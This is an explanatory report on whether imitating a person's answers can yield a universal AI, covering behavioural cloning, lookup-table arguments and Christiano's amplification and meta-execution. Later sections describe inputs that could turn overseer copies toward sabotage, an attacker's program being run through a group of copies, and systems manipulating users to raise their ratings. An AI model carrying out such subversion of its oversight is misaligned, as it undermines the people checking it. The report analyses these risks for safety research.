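# Limits of imitating human answers: can a finite dataset capture enough human judgement to train a universal AI?

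## What it means to imitate a person's answers

Imitation learning is a family of methods for training an AI system on examples of what a person, called the demonstrator, did. *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (2022) gives the usual description, in which researchers train a second agent on recordings of the demonstrator's behaviour so that it behaves similarly. The behaviour can be driving a car, stacking boxes or, as in this report, answering questions.

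Suppose a careful retired magistrate answers a million questions about everyday conduct, such as whether you may keep an umbrella that somebody left on the train, or must tell your sister that you dislike her fiancé. At thirty seconds a question, this takes her about four years of full-time work. A model is trained on all her answers, and on new questions of the same sort its answers match hers nearly every time. Then a city council asks the model which of two transit systems to build, and attaches a hundred pages of plans. None of the million questions resembles this one. The model will give an answer, but it may or may not be the one the magistrate would have given after a day's reading and a few telephone calls.

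Most of this story has a real counterpart. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) trained a model, Delphi, on 1.7 million moral judgements, though these came from many American crowdworkers rather than one magistrate. On held-out examples from the same collection, Delphi matched the crowdworkers' judgements 92.8% of the time. It handled some fine distinctions, judging that killing a bear to save a child is okay but killing a bear to please a child is wrong. But it also made mistakes that people rarely make, and Jiang and colleagues give the example of the query "performing genocide if it creates jobs". The training data contained few such cost-benefit trade-offs.

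### The function behind the answers

A perfect copy of the magistrate would have to match her input-output function, P(a | q, c), which is the probability that she gives answer a to query q in a stated condition c. The function covers every query she could receive in that condition, including those that nobody will ever put to her.

A person's answers depend on c, the conditions under which she gives them. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a commentary on the work of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes a person who has between fifteen minutes and a day to respond to an input and can look at as much of it as time allows. If the magistrate has fifteen minutes with the transit plans, she skims them and guesses. If she has a day, she may reach the opposite conclusion. The two time limits therefore define different functions, and a dataset that mixes answers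 from both doesn't describe either one. Her answers also depend on whether she has tools such as a calculator, a telephone or reference books.

Memory is harder to specify. If she remembers yesterday's questions, her answer today depends on them. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) treats both demonstrator and imitator as policies that choose an action given all past interactions, so the history is part of the input. One could instead stipulate that she answers each question with no memory of earlier ones. Mood raises a similar problem. Christiano writes in *Universality and security amplification* that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. Anyone who proposes to imitate him has to decide whether to include the answers he would give on that day.

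The wording of a question is also part of the input. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* warns that people have limited knowledge and various biases, and that what they say about their values depends on how they are asked. Different phrasings of the same question are therefore separate queries and may have different answers.

Even after all this, some variation will remain. If we asked the magistrate the same close question on a hundred identical mornings, she might say yes on seventy and no on thirty. The function then returns that distribution of answers, and a dataset in which she answers each question once contains only one sample from it.

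### Behavioural cloning and its loss

Behavioural cloning is imitation learning in its simplest form, ordinary supervised learning on recorded examples. The trainer collects N pairs, each a query qᵢ with the demonstrator's answer aᵢ. The model takes in a query and assigns a probability p(a | q) to each possible answer. A formula called the loss then scores the model against the record:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(aᵢ | qᵢ)

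The training algorithm repeatedly makes small changes to the model's internal numbers to lower L. The model produces a long text answer in small pieces called tokens, and the log probability of the whole answer is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens.

With natural logarithms, a model that gives her recorded answer a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11 on that example. At 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6, so training rewards only the probability placed on what she said. On the question she answers yes seven times in ten, a model that predicts yes with probability 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61, the lowest possible. Predicting yes with probability 0.9 gives a higher average loss of 0.76. Cloning therefore favours a model that reproduces her hesitations and slips along with everything else in her answers.

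The formula has no term for whether her answer was true or why she gave it. Every example has the same weight, 1/N, so a mistake about genocide adds no more to the loss than an equally confident mistake about umbrellas. The formula also leaves out queries outside the N, so two models with the same loss can differ by any amount on the transit plans.

A further gap appears when answers affect what happens next. Cohen and colleagues point out that we usually want events to unfold much as they would have if the demonstrator had been acting throughout, and that one mistake can change their course. In a long conversation, a single odd reply can lead the model into exchanges that the magistrate would never have had, where her recorded answers are a poor guide.

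Other training methods have the same target but use a different formula. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guest post that summarises Christiano's scheme, mentions training a model to fool a second model, which is trained to tell the first model's actions from the expert's. Today, imitation is usually only part of training. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, describe all current cutting-edge language models as reinforcement-learning agents, which learn from rewards, with a penalty for departing from a "base policy" that only predicts. What imitation can and cannot capture still matters for such systems, because the penalty keeps them close to the base policy.

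### Three things that imitation might mean

The claim that a model imitates the magistrate may mean that it gives the same answers as she would to questions like those in the training data. Delphi's 92.8% measures this kind of imitation. The claim may also mean that the model gives the same answers as she would to every question she could receive, so that its input-output function equals hers. Or it may mean that the model has acquired her judgement, whatever she uses to weigh a lie against a kindness and reach a verdict.

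These are easy to confuse, but a system can do one without another. Delphi matched people well on familiar questions but failed on strange ones. A complete table of the magistrate's answers, if it were possible to build, would match her on every question without exercising any judgement. And a model might weigh considerations exactly as she does but still disagree with her about the transit system, because it read all hundred pages and she skimmed them.

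If we only want to use a person's answers, a model that matches them on every question is enough, however it produces them. But nobody can check that it does, because nobody can ask her every question. So people usually hope that a model can learn the judgement behind her answers, and therefore get unfamiliar questions right too. Machine-learning researchers call a model's behaviour on inputs outside its training data generalisation. They can measure it on questions they thought to hold back from training, but these tend to resemble the training questions.

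Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the ethical competence of language models, and found that existing evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgements on carefully chosen scenarios.

An experiment with a single demonstrator has a different weakness. *On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated large language models* (2023) describes a version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, that researchers trained further on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The researchers showed experts on Dennett's work his own answer to a question beside four from the model. The experts picked out the real one about half the time, compared with one time in five for random guessing. But the test measures only whether an answer could pass for Dennett's, and he might have rejected an answer that did.

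### Why copy people at all

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people want, turned to imitation because training a system to pursue a goal requires specifying that goal, and nobody knows how to write down human values as precise rules. Designers instead use something they can measure. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of using user-reported satisfaction as a stand-in for long-term benefit to society. A system that maximises reported satisfaction may make things look better than they are, or manipulate its users into giving high ratings. An imitator doesn't need a formula for human values, because the magistrate's answers already reflect whatever she values.

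Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, take the safety argument furthest. They observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who did would accept human extinction. A system that seized control and then let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of any person, and an advanced imitator will probably imitate well. They also rebut six counterarguments, most of which involve a subroutine inside the imitator that takes control of it to pursue its own goals. Their argument is good, but it assumes that the imitation stays accurate in situations far from the training data, which the council's question puts in doubt.

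The other drawback is that imitation may not produce a system more capable than the people it imitates. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) holds that there is no reason to believe a model trained purely to imitate would generalise beyond their capability. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* describes a trade-off in which imitation is generally the least risky of the available training methods but severely limits what the system can do. A copy of a magistrate has only a magistrate's ability, though it runs much faster than the original and we can make as many copies as we like.

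### From one copy to a great many

Christiano's iterated amplification scheme is meant to exploit those two advantages. A person H receives a hard question and has several copies of the current model X to help. H asks a subquestion, a copy of X answers it, and after a fixed number of these rounds H writes a final answer. X then learns to reproduce the answers that H and the copies produce together. At the start X answers at random, so H in effect works alone and X learns H's simplest answers. Once X can give simple answers, its help lets H answer slightly better, X learns those better answers, and the cycle repeats.

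Christiano and colleagues tested the cycle on five toy computing tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, using a hand-written algorithm in place of H. The scheme needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to that algorithm per task, whereas ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct examples. This is decent evidence that the training loop can work but, as Christiano and colleagues say, not that people can divide up real problems.

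HCH is the idealised version, with no training and no copying errors. The letters stand for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person answers a question and may pass subquestions to copies of herself, each of whom may pass further subquestions to further copies, until the questions are easy enough to answer directly. Here is a small tree for the council's question, pared down from an example that Christiano and colleagues work through:

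- Which of the two transit designs is better?
  - How useful would each be?
    - How many people travel on these routes now?
    - How many could each design carry?
  - What would each cost?
    - What did comparable projects cost?
    - How does this project differ from them?
  - What could go wrong with each?

Eight copies of the magistrate are at work in this example, which uses invented figures. One copy finds that comparable tramways cost 40 million a kilometre. Another finds that the proposed line is 20 kilometres long and that soft ground will add 100 million. The copy above them combines these answers and reports a cost of 900 million, against 300 million for the rival bus scheme. Another branch reports that the trams would carry 60,000 people a day and the buses 35,000. The copy at the top must decide whether 25,000 more passengers a day, with whatever risks the last branch found,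 are worth another 600 million. None of the copies below her has answered that question, so she applies her own values when she combines their answers. This is how the scheme is meant to work without a written objective.

A separate choice is how much of the plans each copy may see. In one strict version, called the low-bandwidth overseer, each copy may look only at inputs from a small finite set.

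Universality is the question of whether such a tree can grow without limit in ability. A reasoner is universal if, with enough copies, memory and time, it can carry out reasoning of any complexity. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* assumes that anyone above a certain level of general ability, given similarly able assistants and unlimited time and memory, can eventually solve whatever an arbitrarily intelligent system could solve, and that at least some human experts are above that level. *Towards formalizing universality* asks whether there are kinds of reasoning that work but that humans fundamentally cannot understand, then turns to a stricter notion, ascription universality. The assumption that humans are universal is somewhat weaker than it sounds. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano grants that a group may never solve certain problems for lack of knowledge,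 including some that individual people can solve. He hopes that the group could learn to draw on outside expertise instead.

This requires a lot from the training data, because every node of the tree is a query to the same input-output function and many of these queries are unusual. In ordinary life, hardly anyone gives a magistrate a question, along with three answers from people the magistrate cannot talk to, and asks what the magistrate would like to ask next. Christiano and colleagues accept that the training questions must cover every subquestion that arises, as well as the questions people care about in the first place, and they leave it to the system's designer to arrange this.

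A universal AI built from imitation thus depends on two conditions, either of which could hold without the other. The magistrate, copied often enough, must be universal, and some finite collection of her answers must let a model reproduce her input-output function closely enough wherever the tree uses it. Christiano suggests that there may be a "core for reasoning", a set of simple questions whose human answers, looked up often enough, would support arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour. This suggestion bears on both conditions.

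## A finite table of human answers

A core for reasoning would be a table with questions in one column and a person's answers in the other. Since the 1950s, philosophers have argued about machines that run on such tables, mostly in connection with the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer. The computer passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, traces the idea to Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, who remarked in 1956 that a machine with a stored response to every possible input would pass without thinking in any ordinary sense.

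### Block's machine

The philosopher Ned Block worked the idea out in full in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagines programmers considering every sequence of sentences that somebody could type in an hour. There are finitely many, because typing speed and the number of English words are both limited. The programmers keep the sequences in which one party's remarks are all sensible. To make that party's replies consistent, they might imagine what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

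The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds a stored sequence that begins with A and prints its next sentence, B. The judge then types C, and the machine finds a sequence that begins with A, B and C and prints the sentence that follows. A second version stores the conversations as a branching tree, with one reply to each thing the judge might say at each point.

Block concludes that the machine would answer as sensibly as a person but would have "the intelligence of a toaster", since the programmers thought of every clever remark beforehand. He infers that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it is produced. A published reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour matters here, not its inner process. Anyone who only wants to use a person's answers does not need to settle this dispute, and the size of the table is a more pressing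 problem.

If the judge can choose among b remarks at each turn, the tree needs b replies for the first turn and b² for the second, because the right reply depends on both remarks so far. The nth turn needs bⁿ. Block starts from an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. Block supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain a hundred sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. The tree branches only on the judge's fifty sentences, which reduces the count to about 10⁷⁵⁰, but each further exchange makes the tree 10¹⁵ times larger.

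### How long such a machine could talk

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, counted more carefully. If the judge can type up to 500 characters at a time, there are about 7 × 10⁹⁸⁸ possible inputs, nearly all gibberish. McDermott then limits the judge mainly to the 10,000 most common words, with small allowances for invented words and punctuation, which leaves about 3 × 10³⁶⁷ possible inputs for each turn. By comparison, the volume of the observable universe is only about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ Planck volumes (a Planck volume is a cube roughly 10⁻³⁵ metres across). Over fifty exchanges, the number of possible input sequences is about 10³⁶⁷ to the fiftieth power, which is more than 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ (McDermott rounds it down to 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰).

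In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) asked how long a conversation the largest possible table could cover. A table for every conversation that carries n bits of information needs about 2ⁿ entries, so a store of S bits can cover only about log₂ S bits of conversation. At about five bits a word and 200 words a minute, spoken English carries about 16.7 bits a second. Shieber calculated that a memory filling the whole universe, at one bit per Planck volume, could cover 37 seconds of conversation. A universe ten times older, with ten times the radius, would add only about half a second. Allowing for the time signals need to cross the store lowers the limit from 37 to 27 seconds. A store one mile in radius, holding a terabit per cubic centimetre, could cover less than six seconds.

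Block anticipated the objection. He replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence, and that physics might in any case permit infinitely divisible matter. This is a fair answer for his purpose, but it doesn't help anybody who wants to build a system out of recorded answers, because such a system has to be small enough to store. In the council's question from the previous section, if the hundred pages of transit plans run to 200,000 characters, each carrying about one bit of information, a table with a row for every set of plans of that length would need around 10⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰ rows.

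Shieber also uses his bound to interpret test results. If a system can respond sensibly to fewer than half of all possible conversations, the chance that it does well on more than three-quarters of 1,000 chosen at random is less than one in 10²⁶. A system that passes therefore almost certainly has a general ability, and if the conversations last a minute, it cannot have got that ability by storing the replies. The argument's weakness is that it assumes the conversations are chosen at random. Real judges mostly say ordinary things, and a much smaller table could include many of those.

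Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, reports that people still disagree about whether large language models have passed the Turing Test, and about what would follow if they had. But Shieber's calculation shows that if a model can talk sensibly for an hour about whatever a stranger brings up, it is not looking up whole conversations, though it may have memorised many fragments.

Something also has to produce the answers in the table. McDermott starts with an actor who plays Aunt Bertha live at a keyboard, which is plainly cheating. He then imagines 10³⁶⁷ actors, each of whom prepares a reply to one possible next remark. More actors prepare replies two remarks ahead, then three, until they have recorded the whole tree of possible conversations in advance. He argues that the judge is still talking to actors at every stage. But a computer program that modelled a mind could also fill the table,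 by working out its reply to every possible input beforehand. McDermott thinks that such a table might be as intelligent as the program it came from.

Imitation learning combines these two ways of filling the table. People fill in a small number of rows, and a model trained on those rows answers every other query it might receive. The quality of the model's answers depends on how well it generalises, which we cannot determine by counting rows.

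### Looking things up more than once

Block's machine goes down its tree once and stops at the bottom. A machine could do more with a much smaller table if it could consult the table repeatedly and keep notes between lookups. A table of every product of two twenty-digit numbers would have about 10⁴⁰ entries and would not cover twenty-one-digit numbers. A child who knows the hundred products of single digits, and how to add and carry, can multiply numbers of any length without learning more products, given enough paper.

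Christiano's core for reasoning is meant to work like the child's table. In *Universality and security amplification*, he says that a core clearly exists if humans are universal at all, since we could take all the questions a person can articulate in a lifetime. The argument below includes the steps he leaves to the reader.

1. Humans are universal. Enough copies of some person, with enough time and memory, could carry out reasoning of any complexity.
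2. They could do this while communicating only in text, with no copy reading or writing more than a person can in a lifetime.
3. There are only finitely many texts of that length, so only finitely many different queries could ever reach a copy.
4. Every copy starts in the same state, so its reply depends only on the query.
5. Therefore we could replace every copy with a lookup in one finite table, and the group would reason just as it did before.

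The conclusion follows from the premises. The table is finite, but under premise 1, the group can make as many lookups and keep as many notes as it needs, and it does more of both as problems get harder. Block considers the objection that a machine like his can only keep up a conversation of some fixed length, but that objection doesn't apply here.

The argument proves less than it seems to, because the set of questions a person could be asked in a lifetime is very large. Someone who reads 200 words a minute for sixteen hours a day over seventy years takes in about 25 billion bits, at Shieber's five bits a word. The number of different texts of that length has more than seven billion digits. Nobody could write down or store such a table, or ask anyone all the questions in it. Anyone who grants that humans are universal can therefore easily accept that a core exists, but knowing this doesn't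 help an engineer.

The hard part is showing that a small core exists and that somebody can find it. Christiano describes an "impoverished overseer" who can respond only to the billion most common queries, and asks whether enough copies would still be universal. A billion answers at thirty seconds each would take about four thousand years of full-time work. A thousand people could finish in about four years, though the answers would then come from many people rather than one. The dataset would be nearly six hundred times the size of Delphi's. Building it would be expensive but possible, unlike building the lifetime table. However, nobody has shown that a billion answers would be enough for universality.

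Christiano thinks that finding a small core requires a better understanding of intelligence. He suggests it as a problem for the kind of theoretical work done at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that studies the foundations of reasoning and agency. He expects the core to contain something like an account of how people try to answer hard philosophical questions, such as which theory of rational decision is correct, rather than the answers themselves.

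Christiano gives roughly even odds, if amplification works well, to an explicit core that researchers understand and a messy one that a model picks up from people. Someone who accepted that split but gave amplification only a 40% chance of working well would therefore give an explicit core a 20% chance.

The two halves of his estimate lead to different projects. If the core is explicit, researchers could read its rows, argue about them and perhaps prove things about what happens when a machine combines them. If the core is messy, it would be spread through the internal numbers of a model trained on people's answers, and nobody could list its rows. A finite dataset matters most in the messy case, because it is then the only source for the core.

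### The table must be closed

Under Premise 2, copies can ask each other anything a person could put into words, and the lifetime table includes all of those questions. An answer in a smaller table may lead to a question that the table doesn't include.

A table is closed if it contains every query that its answers can generate. Suppose the magistrate's table has a row for "Which of the two transit designs is better?", and her answer there is to ask what each would cost. The table has a row for that too, and it leads to a question about soft ground on the proposed route. If nobody ever asked her about soft ground, the lookup fails and the copies above it never get the figure they need, so one missing row near the bottom of the tree can leave the original question unanswered.

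The answers a copy receives also become part of its next query. In the tree for the council's question, the copy at the top had to weigh two costs against two passenger counts. If each of the four figures could take a thousand values, the table would need 10¹² rows for that step alone. Designers could instead write one row with blanks and have a program fill in the figures.

McDermott discusses the same device. If a judge says that his name is Pradeep, a program with a storage slot for the name needs only one branch of the tree, whereas Block's machine needs a separate branch for every possible name. He rules such devices out because a program that uses them no longer works purely by lookup. A designer who wants a small core has good reason to use them, but then the magistrate's row can no longer depend on the figures, and she might well have answered differently about a tramway that cost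 900 million and one that cost 9 billion.

A small closed table is possible only if the same subquestions keep recurring. If every question raised three new ones, the tenth level of subquestions would contain about 59,000, and the levels would never end. In Christiano's example, someone asking whether an event caused the Great Depression and someone asking whether it resulted from the Spanish flu would both ask when it happened. Dates, prices, definitions and requests for a second opinion recur across many subjects. It is less clear that the hard steps recur, such as noticing that a cost estimate rests on the wrong comparison.

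An incomplete table will fail, but closure alone doesn't make a table useful. A table in which every answer is "I don't know" is closed. A table is also closed if the question of cost leads to the question of ground conditions, which leads back to the question of cost, but the copies will then consult each other for ever.

### The person must start afresh each time

Premise 4 is that a copy's reply depends only on its query. For a real person, this is true only if something resets her between questions, so that she begins each one with the same memories and mood.

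Without the reset, the table has to list sequences of questions. If the magistrate has a thousand possible questions and remembers the last three she answered, the table needs a row for every sequence of four, which is 10¹² rows. If she remembers everything, it needs a row for every sequence of questions she could ever have received. This is how Block's tree grew so fast, since each of its replies depended on the whole conversation.

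Resetting her also makes the table larger, because whatever she would have remembered must appear in the query as notes from earlier copies, and longer queries mean more rows. Nobody can reset a real magistrate. She is four years older by the time she answers the millionth question, so the first million rows record the answers of a person who was changing throughout.

A table also makes her occasional mistakes permanent. Suppose she gets a question wrong one time in ten. If three fresh copies of her answered it independently, the majority answer would be wrong less than 3% of the time. But if the table holds only one recorded answer, there is a 10% chance that it is wrong, and then every lookup will return the same wrong answer, so a majority vote won't help. The designer can avoid this by recording several answers to each question, or the distribution of her answers, but this takes several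 times the resources.

### A universal table with 28 entries

Computer scientists have known since the 1960s that a table can be tiny and still be universal, in one sense of the word, although the worry so far has been that it might have to be enormous.

A Turing machine is a simple idealised computer with a tape as long as it needs. At any moment it is in one of a fixed number of states and reads one symbol on the tape. Its table gives, for each combination of state and symbol, what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. A universal Turing machine can carry out any computation, given a suitable description of it on the tape. Marvin Minsky found one in 1962 whose table has 28 entries, one for each combination of its seven states and four symbols (Neary and Woods, 2011, *The complexity of small universal Turing machines*).

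Minsky's machine works by imitating an even simpler device, a 2-tag system. A 2-tag system reads the first letter of a word, adds the letters specified by that letter's rule to the end of the word, and then deletes the first two letters. For example, if a adds bc, b adds a, and c adds a, then aab becomes bbc, then ca, then a, where the system stops because fewer than two letters remain. With suitable rules, 2-tag systems can perform any computation.

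Researchers have disagreed about whether Minsky's example is truly universal. *On the boundaries of solvability and unsolvability in tag systems* (2009) objects that it is not, because the machine erases its output before it stops. *About Strongly Universal Cellular Automata* (2013), whose author once shared that view, goes through the table and argues that the machine is universal. The dispute matters little here, because Neary and Woods later found a universal machine with six states and four symbols, which makes 24 entries.

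We can turn Minsky's table into 28 questions for the magistrate, such as "You are in state 3 and you see the symbol 1. According to this card, what do you do?" She can answer them all in a quarter of an hour. The table of her answers is closed, because every step leads to another of the same 28 questions. It needs no memory of earlier questions, since the tape stores everything. With enough lookups, it supports computations of any complexity. A core for reasoning must do more than this, since Minsky's table already had these properties in 1962.

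This is not what anybody meant. Those 28 answers contain nothing about the magistrate, and a bus driver with the same card would give the same answers. To learn which transit system she would choose, somebody would have to write a program on the tape that weighs costs against passengers as she does. The intelligence would have to come from whoever wrote the tape, just as it came from the people who filled the table in Block's machine.

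This shows that premise 1 can mean two things, though it doesn't refute Christiano. If "humans are universal" means only that a person can follow the instructions of a universal machine, it is certainly true, but we learn nothing about human judgement from the core it guarantees. If it means that copies of a person, left to their own judgement, would work out how to tackle any problem, it is a much bolder claim, and the small size of Minsky's table is no evidence for it.

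### What else the rows must contain

The 28 entries contain no facts, so the machine cannot determine what tramways have cost in other cities unless that information is on the tape or the machine can look it up. A table of human answers will contain some facts, but they will go out of date. Block concedes that his machine could not discuss the latest news, and suggests that its programmers could simulate a Robinson Crusoe who has heard none for twenty-five years. If the group is to draw on outside expertise, as Christiano hopes, the core also needs rows about how to find things out, such as whom to ask about soft ground and when to doubt a contractor's estimate.

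A table full of facts could still contain bad subquestions. Suppose the magistrate's row for the council's question led to questions about cost and passenger numbers but left out "What could go wrong with each?" Even if every answer further down were true, the copy at the top would recommend the trams with no information about the risk that the ground might subside. Much of the magistrate's judgement lies in which questions she thinks to ask and when she decides she has asked enough. The rows that split up a question therefore most need to come from her, but ordinary records of people's answers are least likely to include them.

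A system can be universal but far too slow to be useful. Anyone who can check a proof can, in principle, find any proof that exists by going through all possible strings of text in order of length, but the number of strings grows exponentially with length. Small universal machines raised a similar worry because the early method of running them took exponential time, so a computation of a thousand steps might have needed about 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Neary and Woods showed that a computation of t steps can be run in time proportional to about t⁴ log² t. For a thousand steps that is still around 10¹⁴, ignoring constant factors. A core for reasoning has to be much faster. In a tree where each question raises three more, thirty levels lead to about 2 × 10¹⁴ questions at the bottom, so the magistrate's answers must also show which branches are not worth following.

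The last requirement is good intent. Minsky's machine would run a program for defrauding the council as readily as one for auditing it. Human answers offer more hope, because a decent person will decline to help with the fraud. But decent answers can combine badly. Christiano imagines a group that asks "What does the user want?", receives a description of the user's values, and then asks which behaviour is best according to those values. Each question is innocent, but together they lead the group to maximise a description that may be wrong, without any single copy having decided to do that. Some query in the table might also turn the person who answers it against the group, for instance through a clever argument for sabotage. Christiano would feel fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ queries contain nothing of the kind, but fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰, which is another reason to want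 the core to be small.

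## What is lost when a person sees only small pieces of a task

One way to keep the core small is to limit how much each copy of the magistrate may read. If she never sees more than a few words at once, she can face only a limited number of questions. Somebody could then record her answers to all of them and look for dangerous ones. But she may no longer be able to use much of what she knows.

### Attacks on the person

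Christiano calls an input an attack if it makes a cooperative person stop cooperating, as a threat or a misleading piece of philosophy might. Adding more copies doesn't prevent this. Nine copies of the magistrate can outvote a tenth who is in a foul mood, but an argument that wins over one copy will win over all ten. A model that imitates her accurately will respond the same way. William Saunders, in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, adds that a larger tree is more dangerous, because more copies mean more chances that one of them meets such an input and can then try to spread it to the others.

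Christiano hopes that attacks have to be fairly complicated. Asking the magistrate whether 900 is larger than 300 probably couldn't turn her against the council, but several pages of argument might. Let kᴬ be the complexity of the simplest attack that works on her, and k⁰ the complexity of questions too simple to break down further. If kᴬ is greater than k⁰, the group can split every dangerous question into pieces too simple to contain an attack. The group is then harder to attack than she is, and a group made of such groups is harder still.

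### Meta-execution

Meta-execution is Christiano's procedure for answering a question when no single copy may read all of it. Everything in the system is a message, made up of a short text and pointers to other messages. A copy can open a pointer to read the message it refers to, or pass the pointer on without reading that message.

Suppose the first copy of the magistrate reads "Which is the better transit design, [1] or [2]?" Without opening either envelope, she asks a fresh copy, "What would [1] cost?" That copy opens [1], finds only "a document with a summary [3] and chapters [4]", and asks another copy to find the chapter on costs in [4], which delegates in turn. Eventually the first copy receives a reply for each design, "It would cost [8]" and "It would cost [9]", and she can ask another copy which is larger without ever seeing a figure.

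Each copy can open an envelope, create a new copy, send a message and wait for the reply, or finish by writing a reply of her own. Christiano also gives the system a budget of operations, and the first copy might start with 10⁹. Opening an envelope or sending a message uses one operation, and she must give part of her budget to anyone she asks a question. At the bottom of the tree, the questions can be as small as yes or no. For example, to read a whole number, the system can ask whether it is zero, then whether it is even or odd, and so on.

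Christiano illustrates how this might protect a person with the example of someone who fails badly whenever she reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". Under meta-execution, one copy of her sees the word "playing" and answers questions about it, while other copies do the same for the other words. The group can work out what the phrase means although no member has read the three words together. An attacker would have to get the group itself to write out the phrase for one of its members, which is probably much harder.

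This protects each copy but may not protect the group. In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed, and $3,000 of it went to Eric Langlois for an objection to meta-execution. Langlois observed that messages and pointers can serve as a Turing machine's tape. A group of copies could therefore end up running whatever program an attacker had written into the input, even though each individual answer would be harmless. The same would happen to the magistrate if she answered from Minsky's 28-entry card. Saunders added that copies who see very little may also be worse at noticing this. Christiano later wrote that the basic approach still seemed plausible to him but that meta-execution on its own clearly couldn't work.

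### How simple is a question?

The plan needs a measure of complexity, and a way of showing that subquestions have less of it than the questions they come from. Christiano imagines that somebody asks him to pick a question at random. He might type random characters, or ask about something that happened to him. Half of the time, he makes up a question at random and then picks one of the subquestions that would arise in answering it. Let μ(Q) be the probability that this process produces the question Q. The complexity of Q is

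k(Q) = −log μ(Q)

With logarithms to base 2, a question that turns up once in 1,024 draws has a complexity of 10 bits, and one that turns up once in a million has about 20. We can now work out when a subquestion Q′ is simpler than the question Q that led to it.

1. Suppose that every question leads to N subquestions, and that Q′ is a subquestion of Q and of various other questions. Call all of these Q₁, Q₂ and so on.
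2. Half of the time, the process makes up a question first. It gets Qᵢ with probability μ(Qᵢ), and then picks Q′ from among the N subquestions with probability 1/N. This route through Qᵢ therefore adds μ(Qᵢ)/2N to the probability of Q′.
3. Adding up all the routes gives μ(Q′) > Σ μ(Qᵢ)/2N. The left side is larger because the process can also reach Q′ in other ways.
4. Q′ is simpler than Q if μ(Q′) is greater than μ(Q). Step 3 guarantees this as long as μ(Q) is no more than 1/2N of the total Σ μ(Qᵢ).
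5. If N is 16, then 1/2N is 1/32, or 2⁻⁵. Somebody who saw only Q′ must have no better than a 1 in 32 chance of guessing that it came from Q, so Q′ must discard about 5 bits of information about the original question.

Suppose the council's question has a complexity of 40 bits, and that 1,024 equally likely questions about various cities all lead to "What does a tramway cost per kilometre?" This subquestion is then more than 32 times (1,024/32) as probable as the council's question, so its complexity is below 35 bits. If only eight questions lead to it, the formula guarantees only that its complexity is below 42 bits, so it may be no simpler than the council's question.

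Christiano says of this definition that "there's no way that this is the right definition to use", and he expects somebody to find a better one, but it still shows the difficulty. Hiding a question's purpose from the person answering it reliably makes the question simpler by this measure, yet people often need to know the purpose to answer well. Asked what a tramway costs, the magistrate might give a curious neighbour a round figure but insist on a surveyor's report for a council about to sign a contract.

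### Searching for attacks

Small questions have the advantage that people can test them. Christiano estimates that someone who writes a new question every thirty seconds, forty hours a week, will produce about 200,000 in a year, so ten people would need fifty years to write 100 million. But he suspects that people who put a little effort into looking for attacks would find them ten to a thousand times as often as random sampling would. If so, the ten testers could match 100 million random questions in between three weeks and five years.

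He concludes that such a test is easy, and he would be surprised if it found an attack that worked on a careful person whom researchers had briefed on every problem they could think of. This is why he is confident about 10⁸ questions. He doesn't know at what point between 10⁸ and 10³⁰ questions the attacks would begin. Ten testers would need about 5 × 10²³ years to write 10³⁰ questions, so nobody could settle this by testing.

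Even if testers sampled 100 million questions at random and found no attack, they could only be 95% confident that fewer than about three questions in 100 million are attacks. An attacker needs only one and doesn't choose questions at random. The safest arrangement is a table small enough for the testers to check every row.

### How much could she see?

Saunders contrasts a low-bandwidth overseer, who passes along anything outside her finite set without seeing it, with a high-bandwidth overseer, who has between fifteen minutes and a day to read what she can. He estimated that a low-bandwidth overseer could see between 26.6 and 99.7 bits if the set had between 10⁸ and 10³⁰ members. The table gives his figures and the number of bits in each unit.

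| What the overseer sees | Bits per unit | Set of 10⁸ inputs | Set of 10³⁰ inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, each in one of 16 shades of grey | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| Lower-case letters in any order | 4.7 | 5 | 20 |
| Words in any order, from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 13.3 | 2 | 7 |
| Words of typical English text | 2.6 to 2.7 | 10 | 38 |

The last row seems to overstate how many words the overseer can read. It implies that an English word carries fewer than three bits, whereas Shieber assumed about five in his calculation about memorised conversations. At five bits a word, the overseer could read between five and twenty words. A copy of the magistrate limited to five words, the safe end of that range, cannot read the eight-word question "Which of the two transit designs is better?" unless that question is in the set.

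Saunders adds that a finite lookup table could replace a low-bandwidth overseer, so anyone who doubts that many copies of such a table could do a task should also doubt that many copies of the overseer could.

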